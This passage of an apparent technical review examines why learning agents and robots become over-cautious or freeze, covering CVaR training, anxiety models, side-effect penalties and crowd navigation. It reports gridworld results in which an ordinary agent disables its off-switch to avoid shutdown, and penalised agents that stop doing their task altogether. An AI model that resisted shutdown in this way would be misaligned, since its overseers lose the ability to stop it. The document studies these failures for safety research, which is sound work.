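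The standard learning method collects 400 runs at a time, keeps the twenty worst and adjusts the policy to improve on those. During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of its runs, but none of these was ever among the twenty worst. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the twenty worst runs, and each scored −32. Because these scores were identical, they gave no information about how to improve the policy, and the agent never learned the long route. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*.

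They also proved that more training is unlikely to help. Let β be the share of runs tied at the lowest score, N the number of runs collected at a time and n the number of training steps. If β is larger than α, the chance of escaping is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With β at 25%, α at 5% and 400 runs per step, the chance of escaping within a million steps is less than one in ten million. The proof requires a group of runs with exactly the same score, which is common when rewards come in fixed amounts.

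Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. Training starts with α at 1, so that the agent learns from all its runs, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampling program makes dangerous conditions more frequent, for example by placing guards in the maze more often. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training used both parts. Without the gradual change in α, it still did not learn from its successful runs, and without the extra guards it learned the short route.

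The method also helped in a driving simulation in which the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the cost in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse on those runs than an agent trained on the ordinary average. In a third test, on allocating computer servers, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand surged.

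These results are good evidence that over-caution can come from the learning method as well as from the objective. But CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is easier in a simulator than on a road. It also works with only one family of learning algorithms, and its schedule for lowering α is a rule of thumb.

### Pessimistic look-ahead and anxiety

Psychologists have used similar planners to model anxious people who avoid situations long before any danger arises. An ordinary planner wouldn't do this if it could avoid the danger later. *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian, who is in danger from cars but gains little extra safety by staying indoors if traffic signals are reliable.

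Their model changes one assumption. At each step the agent still takes the action with the highest score, but it calculates that score as if it might choose badly afterwards. The value of the next state becomes

w × (value of the best action) + (1 − w) × (value of the worst action).

At w = 1 this is ordinary planning, and at w = 0 the agent expects to make the worst choice every time. Suppose the agent is on a path that leads to a cliff. It can leave safely at any point for a score of 0, and going over the edge scores −20. At w = 1, every point on the path has a value of 0. At w = 0.5, the last point before the edge has a value of −10, the one before it −5 and the next −2.5. At w = 0, every point has a value of −20.

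Zorowitz and colleagues simulated this on an open grid with one rewarding square and one harmful square. When w was 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those beside it. At 0.5, negative values spread to the surrounding squares, and at 0 they spread further and the agent took a wider detour. When the agent had to learn the values from experience, the negative region grew gradually, and the agent could end up expecting no reward and not acting.

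The model also reproduces some laboratory findings. In the balloon task, simulated agents stopped pumping earlier when w was 0.6 than when it was 1, and earlier still at 0.2. Anxious people also tend to cash out early. In another simulation, the best route began with a loss of 70 and recovered it later, but an agent with w at 0.5 avoided that route because it expected to choose badly after the loss. The most specific support comes from an experiment in which people fled from virtual predators. More anxious participants fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. This fits a bias about future choices better than a general dislike of danger. Most of the other simulations show only that the model can produce the right kind of behaviour, and other models might produce it too.

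In a second explanation, based on CVaR, people expect to choose well but give extra weight to rare disasters. *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) used CVaR to model excessive avoidance. According to Mahajan and Seymour's review, Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent that plans between decisions by replaying selected experiences, with CVaR as its objective, and linked this replay to worry and rumination.

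It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent weights danger too heavily or overestimates how likely it is. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* modelled mice approaching an unfamiliar object, some boldly and others in short, cautious visits. A low α in nested CVaR and a pessimistic initial belief about the danger both produced short visits, and the data could not distinguish the two.

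## Experiments: penalties on side effects and robots among people

Some of the clearest experiments on penalties that stop an agent from acting concern *side effects*, changes to the world that the task doesn't require, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note in *Conservative Agency* that designers often get a reward function wrong. Designers can correct it later, but by then a factory robot may have wrecked an expensive machine. Nobody can list every such accident in advance, so Turner and colleagues penalise the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. A wrecked machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

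They call the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, R_1 to R_n, which can be random. For each one the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the return it could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|.

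The agent divides this by scale(s), the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅), and subtracts the result from the ordinary reward R with a weight λ:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, with values of 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers the first value to 3 and leaves the second at 4. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 10, so at λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.15 for the push. Doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, because the agent compares each action with doing nothing.

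### Why the agent stops when λ exceeds 1

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In four of them, reaching a goal square earns 1 and ends the episode. Once the episode is over the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every Q_i for that last move is 0. The penalty then equals the scale, the ratio is 1, and reaching the goal scores

1 − λ.

At the researchers' usual setting of λ = 0.67, reaching the goal is still worth 0.33. When λ is above 1, reaching the goal scores below 0 and waiting scores 0, so the agent never finishes. Because the agent is certain to incur this penalty, the penalty only has to exceed the reward to make it freeze.

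Dividing by the scale keeps this threshold at 1 in every environment and for every set of random auxiliary functions. The threshold depends on the reward for the goal, and would rise to 10 if the designer made the goal worth 10. It is also unrelated to harm, since finishing the task incurs the largest penalty only because the episode ends there.

The five worlds each test for a different side effect:

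- The shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- A person paces back and forth across the agent's route.
- An off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- A vase moves along a conveyor belt towards its destruction, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing it.
- A pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

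The researchers recorded 1 point for completing the task and −2 for the side effect, but the agent received only the first. An ordinary learning agent trapped the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. The AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, using auxiliary values that a separate agent had learned for thirty random reward functions. It achieved the best possible outcome in all five worlds, which in the off-switch world meant letting itself be switched off before reaching the goal.

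One version of AUP learned from experience, without looking ahead. In the crate world, a small weight λ made the penalty too weak to justify the longer route, and the agent began trapping the crate again. As few as five random auxiliary functions were enough for good results. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement carried a substantial penalty.

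Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a large penalty weight λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. The early failures are harmless because the agent does nothing. The method works only if, as λ falls, useful behaviour returns before the side effects do.

### What the agent's actions are compared with

The penalty depends on a *baseline*, the situation with which the agent compares the results of its actions. Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and ran the planners again:

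| Comparison | Failures in the five worlds |
|---|---|
| With the start of the episode | Blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch |
| With a world in which the agent had never acted | Put the rescued vase back on the belt |
| With doing nothing from this step on | None |
| With doing nothing from this step on, counting only losses | Disabled the off-switch |

If the baseline is the start of the episode, the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause, such as the pallet's movement or the hands of a clock. The second baseline avoids this but causes the odd behaviour with the vase. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every step. The agent collects its reward for the rescue, then returns the vase to the belt to cancel the deviation.

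The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is reset at every step, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. This baseline also guarantees that waiting scores 0, whatever the agent has already done, which is one of the conditions for freezing.

A penalty that counts only losses in auxiliary value can fail to deter an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent would be shut down for doing nothing, disabling the switch can *increase* its auxiliary values. Penalising changes in both directions removes this loophole, but it also penalises improvements the designer would welcome, such as the agent becoming more capable of doing the right thing.

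The off-switch world shows why the planner has to look ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is still running, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a value of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward afterwards and disable the switch one step later. The two values differ by only 1, although disabling the switch prevents the shutdown and continuing to do nothing leads to it.

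The nine-step planner avoids this mistake by simulating one action followed by inaction and comparing the result with inaction throughout. The agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but is off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. The exact horizon made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events. The version without look-ahead left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never reached a goal in the other worlds either.

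These worlds are only a few squares across, and Turner and colleagues built each one to expose a particular incentive. The results are good evidence about the baselines, but they don't show how easily a designer could find a workable weight for a harder task.

### A sweep in which doing nothing scored best

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to fixed rules. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a sweep in which researchers trained SafeLife agents under a range of side-effect penalties. They scored each agent by

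75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

A dummy agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. If reward and side effects are both fractions between 0 and 1, an agent that takes 1,000 steps to earn 60% of the reward gets 45 points before the penalty for side effects, and side effects of 22.5% reduce its score to 0.

The harder of two tasks was to create patterns in marked squares without disturbing the green patterns in the way. Some agents earned moderately high rewards and others caused few side effects, but none did both. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, and the dummy would have scored higher than all of them. That ranking depends on the factor of 200, and a designer who cared less about the green patterns could reasonably prefer some of the trained agents.

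The easier task was to remove patterns, and most agents did well at it. The size of the penalty hardly mattered while its weight was small. At a weight of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agents had given up on the reward. (This weight isn't on the same scale as AUP's λ, so it can't be compared with the threshold of 1.)

At the penalty weights in between, performance had already fallen but safety hadn't yet improved. An agent that maximised its score exactly would give up reward only in return for fewer side effects, so difficulties in learning must account for part of the drop. Lowering the weight until the agent became useful wouldn't have found a good compromise here, because none of the weights tested gave one.

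In the third task, agents had to reach an exit through either a region of fragile green patterns or a region of yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it stayed substantial, and agents didn't reliably learn to choose the yellow region at any setting. A penalty's weight sets how heavily damage counts against an agent, but it doesn't help the agent recognise which patterns are easy to damage.

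A discount factor close to 1 could also have removed the reason to act. In the pattern-creation task, creating a pattern and later destroying it would have cancelled out, so an agent would have had no reason to build anything. The researchers kept the factor at 0.97 so that agents got credit for new patterns even if they later destroyed them by accident. The sweep covered one set of agents trained in one way, so its results don't set a limit on what other methods can achieve.

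### Robots that freeze in crowds

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the *freezing robot problem*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, even though a workable path usually exists.

The obvious explanation is uncertainty about where people will walk. A simple planner predicts that each pedestrian will keep roughly the same velocity, and it allows for more error the further ahead it looks. Suppose it keeps clear of a circle around each person, with a radius of 0.3 metres now and 0.2 metres more for every second of look-ahead. Four seconds ahead, each circle covers 3.8 square metres. With one person for every two square metres of floor, the circles' total area is nearly twice that of the floor, so few gaps remain.

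Researchers therefore tried to predict each person more accurately or to limit how fast the uncertainty grows. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that tolerates more risk at later steps, where its predictions are least certain. This lets it avoid imminent collisions and still find a path through a crowd. The approach is reasonable because the robot replans with newer observations before it reaches those later steps.

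But Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument. Even with perfect predictions of where everybody will walk, the planner has to fit the robot's path into the space people leave free. As more people enter a fixed area, that space shrinks and the cost of the best remaining path keeps rising. Uncertainty can only make this worse, so removing it can't solve the problem in a dense enough crowd.

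A fairly sparse crowd can cause the same trouble. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed sends it around the whole group, even when they would be willing to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to get out of people's way hit a wall. Recorded tracks show the people around it passing between one another.

People get through crowds because they adjust to each other. Trautman considered predicting how people would respond to each path the robot might take, but rejected this because a planner that expects everyone to give way would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His remedy predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. It starts with a separate probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. For every pair at every moment, it then multiplies the probability of a combination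 of paths by

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two of them are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at three times h. Combinations in which people and robot bend around each other therefore come out as the most probable, and the robot follows its own part of the best combination.

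This reduction applies to the probability of a set of paths instead of to a reward. The factor never reaches zero when α is below 1, so the planner can still rank the options in a tight crowd. Waiting also gets no special score. The calculation treats the robot's goal as an observation of where the robot will end up, which makes standing still improbable from the start. If somebody doesn't make room, the observations of that person's movement gradually outweigh the assumption that people will cooperate, and the robot goes around.

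Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. In crowds approaching one person per square metre, the full version, which also allowed for several possible destinations, did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full version. A purely reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

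This comparison counts unsafe behaviour, so it is better evidence about safety than about how often robots froze. The two are related, though, because an abrupt evasive manoeuvre can be more dangerous than slow progress. Overhead cameras also helped the robot by tracking the diners. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes a further problem that may affect a robot with only its own sensors, which is that people can block its view of the landmarks it uses to locate itself.

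### No collisions, but many robots out of time

A recent crowd planner shows how much a very large penalty can reduce a robot's progress. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, Mundane (2026) simulated a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that has 20 seconds to reach a goal 14 metres away. At each decision, the planner simulates 512 action sequences over the next four seconds and takes a weighted average of them, with more weight on those with lower costs.

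The planner predicts where each pedestrian will walk and surrounds that position with a penalty field, which extends further in front of the person than behind and grows with walking speed. At the centre of the field, the penalty is 1 for each simulated step of a tenth of a second, which the planner multiplies by 1,000,000. Two weights of 1,000 draw the robot towards the goal, one on its distance from the goal and one on the square of its distance at the end of the plan. A weight of 5,000 penalises departures from its reference path.

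At the start, the robot can get at most 8 metres closer to the goal in four seconds, which lowers the two goal costs by 168,000 in total. A single step at the centre of a person's field adds 1,000,000, and a step 3.4 metres directly in front of a person walking at 1.2 metres per second adds about 168,000. Progress lowers the goal costs less near the goal because the distance is squared. With two metres to go, finishing the trip lowers them by only about 6,000, and one step 5.8 metres in front of the same person adds as much. Standing still near people also adds cost, so the robot doesn't always wait, but it gives up a great deal of progress for a little extra distance from people.

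Mundane compared this planner with a baseline that treats people as fixed obstacles at their current positions. Each row gives percentages of 100 runs:

| Planner | Pedestrians | Reached the goal | Hit someone | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Baseline | 4 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| Baseline | 7 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| Predictive | 1 | 93 | 0 | 7 |
| Predictive | 4 | 78 | 0 | 22 |
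| Predictive | 7 | 41 | 0 | 59 |

With seven pedestrians, the predictive planner reached the goal in fewer than half of the runs, but still more than twice as often as the baseline, a difference that the time-outs alone don't show.

The two planners use different predictions as well as different cost functions, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement, or of the delay, comes from the weight of 1,000,000. Testing the same predictions with several smaller weights would help separate the two effects. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The conditions were also favourable, because the planner received every pedestrian's exact position from the simulator and the pedestrians followed simple, predictable paths.

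Mundane attributes the time-outs to waiting. When predicted danger covers most of the corridor, the sequences with the least forward progress have the lowest costs. He distinguishes this from the classical freezing robot problem because the cause is too much weight on risks that haven't yet materialised, and a designer can change that weight without replacing the planner. Waiting may not explain all the time-outs. With seven pedestrians, the average path was 18.75 metres long, although the goal was 14 metres away, so many robots were evidently moving, and some probably ran out of time on long detours.

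One remedy Mundane proposes is to lower the weight on people when no low-cost sequence exists. The shaping method for dense crowds described earlier weakens its pedestrian term in a similar way. This risks giving the robot the least protection against collisions in the most crowded places. A self-adjusting weight would rise again after a loss, but that loss might be a collision with a person.

### When running out of time is as bad as a collision

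A designer can also discourage waiting by penalising it. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (November 2026), in *TASC*, trained a policy for a service robot in a simulated room ten metres square. The robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for hitting a person, hitting a wall or running out of time. Under the corridor rule, an agent that is penalised equally for waiting and for disaster will accept any risk of disaster below 100%.

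The results are consistent with this. The robot ran out of time in at most 0.4% of the 10,000 runs at each crowd size. Its collision rate with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five people to 8.6% with seven and 17.4% with ten.

The time-out penalty is weaker than it looks. The robot acts sixty times a second with a discount factor of 0.995, so a loss of 50 points ten seconds away counts for only about 2.5. The robot also receives no information about how much time is left. Smaller rewards for movement probably matter as well. The robot earns about 1.65 points a second from these when it drives straight at the goal at full speed, and none when it stands still. With a 50-point penalty for collisions, one second of such driving offsets about a 3% risk of a collision.

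Malmir and colleagues also examined the moments before each collision. In runs with ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was almost stationary in 38%. Most of the collisions were therefore people walking into the robot. The simulated people steer around a robot they can see, but they don't slow down for it.

To test this, the researchers added a rule that stops the robot whenever its estimated time to a collision falls below a threshold. These are the percentages with ten pedestrians:

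| Robot stops if a collision is closer than | Reached the goal | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 78.8 | 17.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 79.8 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 seconds | 76.0 | 19.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 seconds | 68.0 | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 2.0 seconds | 52.9 | 30.9 | 14.0 |

A brief stop at the last moment helps slightly, but stopping earlier makes both collisions and time-outs more common. Waiting is dangerous here, as it is under the crumbling ceiling, so preferring to wait doesn't make the robot safer. Real people usually walk around a stationary robot, so Malmir and colleagues consider a temporary stop the safer failure outside the simulator and don't recommend aiming for their low time-out rate. They suggest more realistic pedestrians and an explicit limit on collisions.

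The time-out penalty may not be the only reason the two studies differ, because Mundane's robot plans ahead and moves among people on fixed paths, while the other robot follows a learned policy among people who partly react to it. A direct test would be to train a version with a smaller time-out penalty, which Malmir and colleagues didn't do.

They did find a kind of freezing unrelated to danger. They retrained the policy eight times, four times without its estimate of the time to a collision, and six of the resulting policies stood still in an empty room. All eight moved normally when one person was present. The researchers give no cause, but the defect shows that a robot can stand still without being over-cautious.

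### Bad memories on a grid

An agent can also learn penalties from experience. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, simulated an agent that searches for food on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent can see every food square but not which ones are poisonous. After eating poisonous food, it adds a penalty to the squares involved, and its route planner takes these penalties into account. Eaten food disappears and new food appears elsewhere, so a penalty can remain after the danger that caused it is gone.

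Howard shows two detours from the agent's logs. In one, the agent took twelve moves to reach a food square ten moves away, and remembered costs made up about 40% of the chosen route's total of 20.2. In the other, it walked five moves to one food square when another was four moves away.

The logs support Howard's explanation better in the second case than in the first. They give the rejected routes' costs without any memory, but also list the amount of bad memory along each route. If the planner had converted memory into cost at the same rate for both routes, the rejected route would have cost about 8.0 in the second case, more than the chosen route's 7.8. In the first case, it would have cost about 19.4, less than the chosen route's 20.2, so something else may have contributed to that detour.

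Both detours are short, and the agent still gets its food. The larger concern is that an agent that avoids a square, like a frozen agent, never finds out that the square has become safe.

The simulation illustrates one of fourteen catalogued ways a planner can go wrong. Another is *paralysis*, in which the agent keeps planning but never takes a step. In Howard's example, two routes have nearly equal costs, and starting to move carries a small additional cost. Waiting one more step always has a slightly lower estimated cost than committing to either route, so the agent puts off the decision every time it replans, even though no large penalty is involved. In a variant called *exploration paralysis*, the agent places too high a cost on uncertainty, so it wanders within the part of the map it knows even though its goal lies outside.

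Howard proposes three main remedies for paralysis. In the first, an agent that hasn't moved for a certain time takes the best safe step and commits to the next few. In the second, the agent may stay idle only if moving is worse by some margin. The third is an "anti-idle tax" that grows while the agent stands still and resets when it moves. Howard didn't test these remedies in the simulation.

The corridor shows why the tax has to be combined with the commitment. With a penalty of 10,000 for a fall, crossing scores about −947. If the tax lowers the score for waiting by 1 at every step, the agent sets off after about 947 steps. But the tax resets as soon as the agent moves. Crossing from the second tile still scores about −856, so the agent waits another 856 steps. If it doesn't fall, it reaches the goal after more than 5,000 steps of waiting. Committing to ten steps would remove every wait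 except the first and leave the risk of a fall unchanged.

Both remedies can therefore push an agent into a danger the designer meant it to avoid. Howard cancels the commitment if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.
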